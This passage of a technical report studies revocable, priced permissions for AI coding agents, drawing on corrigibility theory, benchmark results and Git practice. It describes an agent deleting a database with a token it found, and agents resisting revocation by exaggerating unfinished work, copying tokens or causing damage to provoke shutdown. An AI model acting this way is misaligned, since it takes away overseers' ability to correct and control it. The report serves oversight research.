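The limit on total exposure would hold for any metered budget. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the multipliers, surcharges and visible prices add no guarantee of their own and only affect what the agent can buy. The limit also covers only what the agent holds, not the harm it does.

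The guarantees also depend on four assumptions. The baseline must stay within the ceiling. Someone must correctly label the permissions that involve untrusted input, sensitive data or an outside channel. Credentials must expire with their leases, and the issuer must be able to revoke them within a known time. The most demanding assumption is that the agent has no way to act except through the issuer.

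PocketOS shows how easily that last assumption can fail. Its agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. An issuer that didn't know about the token could not have charged for it, ended it or counted it towards the ceiling, so its records would have shown the agent at its baseline while the agent deleted the database.

Labelling is difficult even in the example. The third property is supposed to cover any channel that changes things, but Parkinson and colleagues assign it only to writes in public repositories. If they also assigned it to writes in private repositories, an agent that had read public issues could not fix a build in a private repository. They also admit that the ceiling would stop an agent from moving private code into a public project even when it had a good reason, unless the owner approved an exception or another trusted process cleaned the material first.

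Some of the parts already exist. GitHub can issue apps tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories. Shorter leases would need a service that checks for revocation during use, or a program between the agent and GitHub. Parkinson and colleagues leave building and testing the issuer to future work.

### Prices, empty budgets and unfinished work

The weights are arbitrary. Parkinson and colleagues reply, correctly, that the guarantees hold for any positive weights, but the limit on exposure is in the same arbitrary units. If every weight is ten times too low for the budget, the guarantees still hold and the agent can have ten times as much access.

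It is also unclear how large a budget should be. According to *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control*, earlier research focused on how to add budgets to access control and paid less attention to their size. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying records of normal work and attacks to find settings at which normal tasks rarely need the owner's involvement and attacks quickly run out of budget.

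An attacker could also drain the budget on purpose to stop legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues treat this as a loss of availability, not safety, but the loss could be substantial. After the attack in the example, the empty budget needs two hours to refill completely, and the burst of requests has increased the amount each new request uses. If the agent kept making one request a minute until it had made all 22, a little over an hour would pass before it again had enough budget to read and write for a repair without the owner's help.

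People who have to renew leases by hand will probably approve the requests without reading them, as they do with other prompts. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) set the long-term goal of not prompting users about requests that are expected, reversible or of no concern to them. Similarly, an agent with a budget can renew permissions without asking anyone if they use little of the budget.

But some permissions may then never end. In the example, read access to one private repository uses 3 units of the budget a minute, while the budget refills by 5. If the agent requested access again every hour, it would use only about 3.25 units a minute even with the surcharge, so it could keep the permission for as long as the task lasted without reducing its budget. The audit might not reveal this, since it counts how many tasks used a permission and not how long each task took. A lower refill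 rate would prevent such indefinite renewal but leave less for legitimate work. A limit on the number of renewals seems simpler.

A permission can also end too soon. When a workstation's lease on a file runs out, it only has to request a new one, but an agent that loses write access halfway through a job can leave the code broken. Giving stronger permissions shorter leases may make this worse, since a half-finished change to a database's structure can be harder to repair than a half-finished code edit.

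The budget can also end a permission before its lease expires. Suppose the agent has 140 units left when it asks for read and write access, which uses 14 a minute. It passes the ten-minute check. Allowing for refills, its budget falls by 9 a minute and runs out after about 15 and a half minutes, although the write lease lasts 20. The issuer could avoid this by checking that the budget covers the whole write lease, for which the agent would need 180 units at the start.

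An agent that can see its remaining time and budget could also renew its permission early, or put off a step it can't finish. If it still runs out of time, it may lose the permission it needs to clean up. The owner could let it keep a narrower permission for a few more minutes, one that allows it to restore the previous versions of files it changed but not to make new changes.

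## Whether an agent has reason to accept losing a permission

An agent might renew its write access to finish a repair, as its owner wants, or because extra access makes its goal easier to reach. The owner would find it hard to tell the difference. The revocation cost, R, has so far covered the owner's effort and the disruption, but it also depends on how the agent responds. An agent can describe a finished job as unfinished, arrange its work so that more of it depends on the permission, or keep a copy of the token in its notes.

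In this report, an agent has a reason to do these things if doing them scores better by the goal it pursues. The agent doesn't have to want or fear anything.

### Why more options usually help

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of an old argument that most goals are easier to reach with more options. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent's actions determine the probability of reaching each next state. The paper defines the agent's *power* in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

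Suppose an agent can finish in state A, B or C, and needs a certain permission to reach C. The rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent gets the best of three rewards if it has the permission, which averages 3/4, and the best of two if it doesn't, which averages 2/3. If the owner switches the agent off, it gets the reward of the "off" state, which averages 1/2. Revoking the permission is in this sense a partial form of switching off. It lowers the agent's average reward by 1/12, a third of the 1/4 lost by switching off.

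In this example, keeping the permission is never worse than giving it up, but it is strictly better only for the third of reward functions that rank C highest. If keeping it carried any penalty, giving it up would be better under at least two thirds of the reward functions.

The theorem applies to optimal policies, meaning agents that make the best possible choice every time. It also requires the environment to have certain symmetries, roughly that one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. The conclusion holds for most reward functions, not all. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the optimality condition and covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

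Counting reward functions is a weak way to predict what a particular agent will do, because developers train an agent such as a coding assistant towards certain goals rather than picking its goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave, and this seems right. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that an agent will be indifferent to losing access, but it is a poor basis for predicting that the agent will resist.

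Another of the results matters more for reversible grants. If an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, its power in the two can differ by at most

$$(c - b)(1 - \gamma),$$

where rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that can count on getting a permission back at the next step therefore loses almost nothing by returning it. Like people, agents have less reason to hoard what they can easily get again. But this helps only with permissions that the agent returns between jobs. An owner who revokes access because she suspects an attack has no intention of giving it back a moment later.

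By the same reasoning, an agent with a bad goal has reason to behave well during a trial if good behaviour earns it more permissions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. Their agent tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what she values. It is considering an action and has three choices:

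- It can act at once, bypassing her.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is a change to a live database, worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good change and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. The gain of 6 is the expected harm she prevents.

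Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, when the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision gives the agent information it lacks, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off.

Now suppose she errs with probability $e$, whichever kind of change it is. Waiting is then worth

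$$0.7 \times 10(1 - e) - 0.3 \times 20e = 7 - 13e,$$

which is better than acting at once as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46. That sounds undemanding, but the two kinds of error have different effects. If she wrongly stops a share $f$ of good changes and misses a share $m$ of bad ones, waiting is worth $7(1 - f) - 6m$. The professionals in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. With a person like that, waiting is worth only about 1.8 even if she never stops a good change, and once she wrongly stops more than about 12% of them, the agent does better by bypassing her. Tiring people out with prompts therefore weakens the agent's reason to defer to them, as well as the protection they provide.

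Losing one permission is easier for the agent to accept than being switched off, because it can still do something useful. Suppose that without write access it could report the fault for the person to fix, which is worth 2. Waiting is now worth $7.6 - 12.2e$. If she errs more than about 46% of the time, the agent does better to give up the permission and report the fault than to wait. Bypassing her is never its best choice, because reporting is worth a certain 2, while acting at once has an expected value of 1. An owner can sometimes make revocation easier by leaving the agent something useful to do without the permission.

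A more confident agent is much less willing to wait. If it puts the chance that its change is good at 99% instead of 70%, and has no alternative job, it should wait only for a person who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that the change is good, any chance that she will wrongly stop it gives it enough reason to bypass her.

An agent is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Refusing becomes a problem when the agent is more certain than it should be about what its owner wants. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what its owner wants can't choose a useful action to propose.

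The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the person values only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with another source of this information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. A coding assistant that can read the company's plans and messages has many such sources.

### When the agent has the wrong goal

The agent in the game is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it is not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory to which the off-switch game belongs.)

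In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. So the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The agent doesn't know that this error is possible.

The faulty agent may correctly take the person's instruction to stop as evidence that $\theta$ is 1, but it then values the risky action at 54 and goes ahead. This disaster happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. That loss outweighs the most she could gain elsewhere, so no instructions she could give make the agent worth using.

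Carey then changes only the agent's programming, so that it shuts down whenever the person tells it to, whatever it calculates. The person can now ask for the safe action and then for shutdown, which yields 1 if the agent is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where the person could stop it, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

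An agent might have learned to measure success by the number of closed issues. When the programmer withdraws its write access, the agent could understand that she dislikes how it closes issues and still score better by its own measure if it kept the access. Its uncertainty about her wishes doesn't give it a reason to accept the loss if it measures the wrong thing.

### Paying for the loss

Another approach is to change what the agent gains or loses when someone stops it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study an agent with a shutdown button and set out five requirements:

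1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps a permission, and its owner will revoke the permission with probability 0.5. To make the loss acceptable, the designer credits the agent with $c$ if the owner revokes the permission. If the agent does nothing to change that probability, its expected payoff is $5 + 0.5c$.

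The agent could cut the chance of revocation to 0.1 by exaggerating how much work remains. The effort lowers its payoff for keeping the permission from 10 to 9, so its expected payoff is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$. This is better than not interfering whenever $c$ is below 7.75. With a similar effort, it could also *raise* the chance to 0.9, perhaps by causing some alarming but minor damage, which is better than not interfering whenever $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. They warn that an agent with too large a payoff for shutdown might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press the button.

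In the example, a credit of 10 avoids both. The agent then gets the same whether it keeps or loses the permission, so it has no reason to try to influence the owner. Armstrong (2010) introduced this idea, called *utility indifference*, in a paper of the same name. In the paper's scenario, a person rests a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns against people. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it were somehow indifferent to the explosion.

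An agent that is indifferent to revocation does not resist it, but also has no reason to protect the owner's ability to revoke. Carey's version of the scheme fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, such as letting the agent use the button's hardware for something else. Such benefits are common with permissions. For example, copying a token saves a minute on the next task, so an indifferent agent has no reason not to copy it.

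Someone also has to calculate the credit, which for shutdown takes one comparison, between running and not running. But an agent with ten permissions can hold any of 1,024 combinations, and the value of each combination changes as the agent works. If the designer uses the agent's own estimates of these values, the estimates will be wrong in exactly the cases where the agent's goal is wrong.

### Having no preference

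Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem helps to explain why these repairs are so delicate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his main theorem, published in 2024, which concerns agents that can affect whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Thornley compares the "lotteries", or possible results with their probabilities, after a press and after no press. If the agent prefers a lottery it expects without a press to one it expects after a press, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the press.

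The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of which sound sensible. For example, it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that they do not depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end.

If the theorem carries over to a single permission, an agent that expects even slightly better results with write access than without it will reliably act to keep that access when it can. It may do nothing more drastic than exaggerate its workload, which is far from catastrophic. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether the theorem supports the claim that shutting agents down will be catastrophically difficult.

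An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference between having write access and not having it. If it is merely indifferent, a slight improvement to one side will create a preference. But an agent with *incomplete preferences* may not rank the two at all, and then a small improvement to either need not matter. It could prefer a good repair to a bad one while it has write access, and a clear report to a vague one while it doesn't, without ranking having access against not having it. Saving a minute with a copied token would not make it prefer having access. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for preferences of this kind.

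It may be harder to make an agent that has no preference about losing a permission than one that has no preference about being shut down. Nobody needs an agent to ask not to be shut down, but people do need a coding assistant to ask for write access when a repair requires it. The assistant has to prefer having access when it decides whether to ask, then have no preference between the two when the owner decides whether to revoke it. Perhaps training could produce such an agent, but the theory of the shutdown button doesn't include a method for doing so.

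### Prices and early release

Putting a price on permissions is a more modest way to change an agent's incentives, because it aims only to get the agent to return permissions it isn't using. Parkinson and colleagues argue that releasing idle permissions in their elastic design serves the agent's own objective, since its task stops if its budget runs out. But they concede that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget.

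Both statements can be true, because the number of units a plan uses matters to the agent only if it might run short. In their build repair, the budget easily covered either plan, so with no other work waiting, using fewer units did nothing extra for the agent's goal. If a larger job were waiting, the agent might need the saved units to do it without asking the owner.

Developers could give an agent a reason to accept losing a permission by scoring it in training on how much authority it uses as well as on whether it succeeds. The agent might then leave the job unfinished to use less authority. A bonus for releasing permissions could also lead it to request some only to give them back, which is the same problem as rewarding an agent too much for being shut down. The elastic design avoids this second problem because releasing a permission only stops the deduction for holding it.

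### What agents do when they can choose

There is some evidence on whether agents restrain themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the study of 11 models mentioned earlier, introduced a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the task alone. The lower-privilege tools first return a temporary error, such as a failed connection. A model fails a scenario if, within five turns, it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

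Six models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B, a small model, which failed in 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed in less than 10%. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

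Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. One model's failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after training that made it refuse far more harmful requests. Choosing a tool with limited privileges for a legitimate request seems to be a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

These results reveal little about why models choose stronger tools. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures reduce an agent's confidence in weaker tools, but they leave the mechanism for later work. A model may pick the stronger tool because it looks more likely to succeed, because engineers in its training data did the same, or because it did not notice the difference in privilege. The models also never faced the loss of a permission. All six tools stayed available throughout, nobody tried to revoke one, and using a powerful tool gave the model no lasting authority. The benchmark therefore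 measures careless use of permissions that an agent already has, not attempts to keep them.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The failure rate of one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. An irrelevant note about response times did not lower the failure rate of any model, so the information about privilege caused the drop.

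But most of the improvement was a delay in using powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the notes, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error, and switched to a powerful one. With them, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used the same powerful tool. It called the first tool again, successfully, only when it also had an instruction to prefer least privilege and to retry at the same level first. Across all the scenarios, the notes and the instruction together raised the share that this model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

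When the researchers also tested two local models without errors, the models' use of powerful tools fell to 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. This fits an agent trying to get past an obstacle better than one drawn to power. However, the costs in the notes were only labels. The models had no budget to run down and no permission to release, so it is still unclear whether a real cost would lead an agent to give up access early.

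### Withdrawing access without the agent's help

An owner can check whether GitHub still accepts an agent's token more easily than she can check whether the agent is uncertain about the right things, whether its credit for losing a permission is exact, or whether it ranks having access above not having it. As Carey concluded about shutdown, it is safer to depend on one small, verified component than on all of the agent's beliefs and values being correct. For permissions, that component is the service or issuer that refuses the agent's requests, and it should refuse them whatever the agent calculates.

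Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist and then rely on barriers to contain it, because an agent more capable than its designers might find a way through. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. This is a good reason to keep working on agents' incentives, but not to put off revocation until that work succeeds. Outside enforcement may be the owner's only protection against a faulty agent, and it has little downside when the agent is sound.

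An agent's incentives still matter for the parts of revocation that enforcement does not cover. The issuer can end a permission in a second, but somebody first has to notice that the agent no longer needs it, and the agent is often the easiest to ask. If it says it has finished, the owner can take the permission back at once, since she can grant it again if that was a mistake. If it says it needs more time, she should look at the task and the log before she renews the permission.

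## What version control teaches about reversible trust

An owner can check what an agent has produced more easily than why it produced it. Open-source software projects face the same problem with human contributors, who are often strangers whose motives the project can't assess. Projects accept their work partly because they can inspect each change before accepting it and remove it later. They do this with version control, software that records the versions of a set of files. Git is the most common version control system, and GitHub hosts repositories that use it.

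### Proposing and accepting a change

In Git, a *commit* is a saved snapshot of a project's files, with the author's name, a short message and a link to the previous commit. Following these links back from the latest commit gives the project's history. A *branch* is a name that points to one commit and moves to the new commit when somebody adds one. The course slides *Git data model* explain that commits never change and that creating a branch does not copy the files.

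Suppose the official version of the programmer's code is on a branch called `main`. Her assistant creates a second branch, `fix-build`, and adds three commits to it. `main` still points to the same commit as before, so people who use the official version are unaffected. The assistant then opens a pull request, where GitHub shows the differences between the two branches and reviewers can comment. If the programmer likes the repair, she *merges* it, which adds the three commits to `main`. If she doesn't, she closes the pull request and the official version stays as it was.

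An assistant with write permission could also skip these steps and commit straight to `main`. The owner can prevent this by making `main` a *protected branch*, which accepts changes only through a pull request that somebody else has approved. The assistant can then only propose changes to `main`, and a person decides whether to accept them. The programmer can grant this permission quite freely, because the main harm from a bad proposal is the time she spends reading it.

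The protection has to hold against the token the assistant uses. If the programmer administers the repository and gives the assistant a broad token of her own, the assistant may be able to switch the protection off.

### Two ways to undo a commit

Suppose `main` contains three commits. The programmer made A, the assistant made B, and then a colleague made C. B turns out to be faulty.

The programmer can *revert* B, which adds a fourth commit that makes the opposite changes. All three original commits stay in the history, and anyone who already has them only needs to download one more. The blog post *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* recommends reverting whenever other people may have the faulty commit. The history also shows that the team tried the change and withdrew it.

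Alternatively, she can *reset* `main` to A, which moves the branch name back and removes both B and C from the branch. GitHub normally rejects an upload that would drop commits, so she has to use a *forced push*, which replaces the shared history with hers. Resetting is fine for tidying up commits that nobody else has seen, but here it removes her colleague's work from the official version.

Git keeps a local log of where each branch has pointed, so a developer can usually recover dropped commits for about 30 days. Edits discarded before they were committed are lost. Willison writes in *Using Git with coding agents* that "everything in git can always be undone", which is too strong even for committed work.

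Reverting commits and force-pushing should be separate permissions for an agent. A revert adds a new commit to the history, so if the agent reverts the wrong commit, somebody can revert the revert. A force-push can remove other people's work and the record of what the agent did. Protected branches on GitHub block force-pushes unless the owner allows them.

### Undoing a change when others have kept working

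Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to other people's work when software undoes an agent's edit. In each file test, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the test program then tried to remove the agent's edit. The results were the same for four versions of the file with different characters and line endings.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
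|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file alone |

Most people would first try restoring a saved copy, but this erased the second writer's work in all eight cases where the second writer had changed the file. A *three-way merge* compares the saved copy with the agent's version to identify the agent's changes, then removes only those from the current file. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

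Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git itself, with two sample files for each case. The documented way to undo a commit is a reset that moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files as they are. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything they measured. But if a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the same reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by blocking the reset.

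The instruction fails because it specifies a position in the history instead of a particular change. An owner who revokes "the most recent grant" could likewise revoke the wrong one if somebody else has granted something since, so a revocation should name the specific grant.

Undoing a merge can also lose the record that it was a merge, which is harder to notice. After Git combines two branches, it keeps a few marker files that record the pending merge, and it removes them when someone commits the result. In both tests, the documented undo restored the branch and the files but not the markers. Anyone who then committed the same files would get an ordinary commit, and the history would not show that the two branches had joined.

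Waghmare and Sufi had classified committing as exactly restorable, but the result shows that this is true only under some condition. One failure is enough to disprove a claim that an undo always works, though two sample files are too few to show how often such problems occur.

### Merging again after a revert

Reverting a whole merge creates a problem that appears only later. Torvalds and Hamano (2008), in *How to revert a faulty merge*, describe a team that does the following:

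1. Developers make commits A and B on a side branch, and the team merges the branch into `main`.
2. Something breaks, so the team reverts the merge.
3. The developers add two corrections, C and D, to the same side branch.
4. The team merges the branch again.

The official version now contains C and D but not A and B, so the team has the corrections without the work they were meant to correct. To merge two branches, Git finds the last commit they share and combines what each has changed since. After the first merge, that commit is B, because the revert undid the changes to the files but left the merge in the history. Since then, the side branch has added only C and D, and `main` has removed A and B.

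The remedy is to revert the revert, which brings back A and B, and then merge. If the developers instead rebuilt the branch from scratch with new commits, the team should merge it directly, because reverting the revert would bring back the old versions of A and B and cause conflicts. Git's manual warns that by reverting a merge, you declare that you will never want its changes. Noam (2024), in *Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt*, proposes another procedure to Git's developers because reverting the revert may be hard to remember.

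Something similar could happen when an owner grants a permission again after revoking it. Suppose the programmer revokes a bundle of permissions after an accident, and her software adds a rule denying each one. In June she grants the assistant a corrected bundle. If the old rules still apply, the assistant gets only the permissions that weren't in the original bundle, and the programmer may not understand why it keeps failing. If she deletes the old rules and restores the original bundle, she also restores whatever caused the accident.

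Git's two remedies suggest how to avoid both problems. If the revocation was a mistake, she should restore exactly what she revoked. If there was a real fault, she should make a new, probably narrower grant that does not depend on the old one, and check that no rule left over from the revocation blocks it. This is an argument from analogy, and nobody seems to have measured how often leftover rules cause trouble for agents.

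Torvalds and Hamano also advise teams to find and revert the one faulty commit, if they can, instead of the whole merge. Reverting a merge creates a single large change, so someone who later traces a bug to it can't tell which part is responsible. An owner who withdraws ten permissions at once will also have trouble telling which one caused the harm. If she suspects an attack, though, she should still withdraw all ten.

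### Rules of trust built on reverting

Communities have built different rules on the ability to undo changes. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* describes two policies for software projects, *review-then-commit* and *commit-then-review*. The operating system project FreeBSD has a *Commit Bit Expiration Policy*, under which it withdraws unused rights from its *committers*, the people with permission to change the project's official code. Wikipedia lets nearly anyone change most of its articles.

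| Rule | What is cheap to grant | What is cheap to undo | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, review first | Permission to propose a change | A proposal that nobody has accepted | The proposer can withdraw it, and any committer can veto it |
| Apache, review afterwards | A committer's freedom to make routine changes without asking | A recent change to the code | Any committer can force this with a veto, and the change's author usually carries it out |
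| FreeBSD | Renewed commit rights for a former committer | Commit rights that nobody is using | The project's managers |
| Wikipedia | Permission to edit most articles | A change to an article's text | Nearly anyone |

Under Apache's review-then-commit policy, a change normally needs three votes in favour and none against. Under commit-then-review, committers make changes without waiting for approval, but must remove any change that is vetoed. According to the Apache Software Foundation's voting rules, nobody can override a veto, but it counts only if it comes with a technical reason. According to Apache's glossary, reviewing changes afterwards may let more bugs through. The glossary recommends commit-then-review for rapid prototyping, where waiting for approval would be a greater burden than the occasional revert.

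Apache projects ask for more agreement when a decision is hard to reverse. According to *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), many projects treat silence as consent for routine, reversible decisions but vote on decisions such as a release, which publishes a finished version to users. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. Nobody can veto a release, although one person can block a small change to the code.

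Apache's rules make changes easy to withdraw but cover less fully how to withdraw the rights of the people who make them. Contributors earn commit rights through a record of good work, or "merit". According to the glossary, merit doesn't decay, although people can lose it by violating the community's standards. That may be a fair way to judge past work, but an account with commit rights becomes riskier if its owner has stopped watching it.

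FreeBSD gives this risk as a reason for its policy on inactive committers. Those who work on the source code or documentation may lose their rights after 18 months without a commit, and those who work on "ports", which are outside programs adapted to FreeBSD, after 12. Mingrone (2019) explains in *svn commit* that the project looks for source committers who have been idle for 18 months and takes their rights "in for safekeeping" if three e-mails in a row go unanswered.

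FreeBSD encourages former committers to ask for their commit rights back. This makes withdrawing those rights much less awkward, because nobody has to accuse a volunteer of anything or decide that they will never return. Eighteen months would be far too long for an agent that needs write access for 20 minutes, but the principle of easy removal and easy return applies well to agents. According to FreeBSD's wiki, committers still need their changes reviewed.

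Wikipedia goes furthest in granting permission before review. A visitor can change most articles without opening an account, and readers see the change at once. Every article keeps its history, so another editor can restore an earlier version in a few seconds, often with less effort than the vandalism took. Editors can also abuse reverts, so the English edition generally limits each editor to three reverts per page in 24 hours.

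Nearly everyone on Wikipedia can undo a change, so the site can rely on thousands of people to repair bad edits. Only a small group of administrators can block an account or restrict who may edit an article. An organisation could divide the work similarly by letting any employee undo an agent's edit but only the agent's owner withdraw its permissions.

Wikipedia also shows that this arrangement fails when nobody notices a bad edit. In May 2005, an anonymous editor created an article that falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed up for about four months, although reverting it would have taken seconds. By the time editors removed the text, other websites had copied it.

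### Branches, checkpoints and memory for agents

Programmers already use branches to limit what agents can damage. *Git data model* recommends giving each agent its own branch and *worktree*, a folder that holds one branch's files. Two agents attempting the same repair then can't overwrite each other's files by accident, and the programmer can merge the better attempt and delete the other. The slides also recommend committing a working version before each run, so that a bad edit is easy to undo.

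Worktrees protect against accidents better than against attacks. They keep each agent's files separate but share a single repository, so an agent that can run any Git command may still be able to alter another agent's branch.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to when it judges that it is stuck. The software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder before each of the model's decisions. When the agent goes back, the software restores the context and files together and adds a short summary of what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

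In one test, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue some files, six of which were broken on purpose. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that could only continue from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that had to start over each time recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the job.

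Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established benchmark, where the share rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. They also continued 50 failed runs, each with and without the software. The agent succeeded in 30% of them with it and 8% without it.

Restoring the files and the context together mattered a great deal. Restoring only the context gave a success rate of 43.9%, worse than restoring nothing, because the context then described a folder that no longer existed. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, barely better than restoring nothing.

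These results depend on feedback that few owners can provide for real work. After each failed submission, the test environment told the agent the first requirement it hadn't met. AgentRewind also restores nothing outside the working folder, so it doesn't undo network requests or calls to other services. The summary of the failed attempt helps with the task, but it could also contain a secret that the agent read before going back.

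Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and an owner may want to remove what an agent has stored since a certain point. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete version of these notes every time they change. The user can ask in ordinary language to go back, for example to before a conversation about a trip, and the software searches for the version they mean.

The search for an earlier version often finds the wrong one. Its first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark of long conversations and for 33.4% on another, or 39.4% according to a different passage of the paper. Going back also discards every later version, as a Git reset does, so after a wrong choice the user can lose good notes as well as be left with bad ones. A user who knows the version's identifier can avoid the search. Showing her the version first and keeping the later ones would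 be safer still.

Removing later notes works much better than telling a model to ignore them. Su and colleagues asked three small models questions about an earlier state of the notes. On the first benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, scored 36.1% with ChronoMem, which removes the later notes, and 2.3% when it was only told to answer as if they did not exist. The best alternative, which retrieved relevant old notes, scored 28.9%. ChronoMem doesn't undo actions the agent took based on the notes, such as booking a trip.

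### Where the comparison breaks down

The ability to revert an agent's changes supports generous trust under three conditions. The system must record every change, people must be able to remove one change without disturbing the rest, and no change can have an outside effect until somebody accepts it. A private repository with a protected branch comes close to meeting all three, as do suggested edits to a shared document and e-mails that an agent saves as drafts.

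Version control can't undo the leak of a secret. If an AI assistant commits a password by mistake, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the old commit, where anyone with access to the repository can read it. Rewriting the history doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, so the programmer has to change the password.

Reverting deployed code doesn't undo all its effects, because the code acts on things that Git doesn't record. If a faulty update damages customer records, a revert restores the old program but not the records. Payments and messages usually have no equivalent of a merge. A company can create one for payments by letting an agent prepare them and having an employee release them, but a record of who approved a payment can't reverse it once the money has been sent.

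Many repositories automatically build and test the code in every pull request, so the code runs before anyone has accepted it. If the build can use passwords or send data over the network, a malicious pull request can do harm outside the repository while it waits for review.

The second condition, that people can remove one change without disturbing the rest, becomes harder to meet as agents write more. Suppose each later change has a 2% chance of touching the same lines as a faulty one. If a team makes five changes a day, the chance that it can still remove the faulty change without a conflict after one day is

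$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90.$$

If agents make 50 changes a day, the chance is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Suppose the reviewers can read only 40 of those 50 changes a day. After 20 days they have a backlog of 200, which takes five days to read. If the project reviews changes after committing them, a new change will then have another 250 on top of it by the time somebody reads it, and the chance of removing it cleanly is below 1%. These figures are invented, and people can often resolve conflicts by hand, but the example shows that a change becomes harder to undo while it waits for review. Reviewing before committing avoids this but delays changes, and reviewers will then be tempted to approve them unread, as users do with prompts.

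### Withdrawing trust in a person

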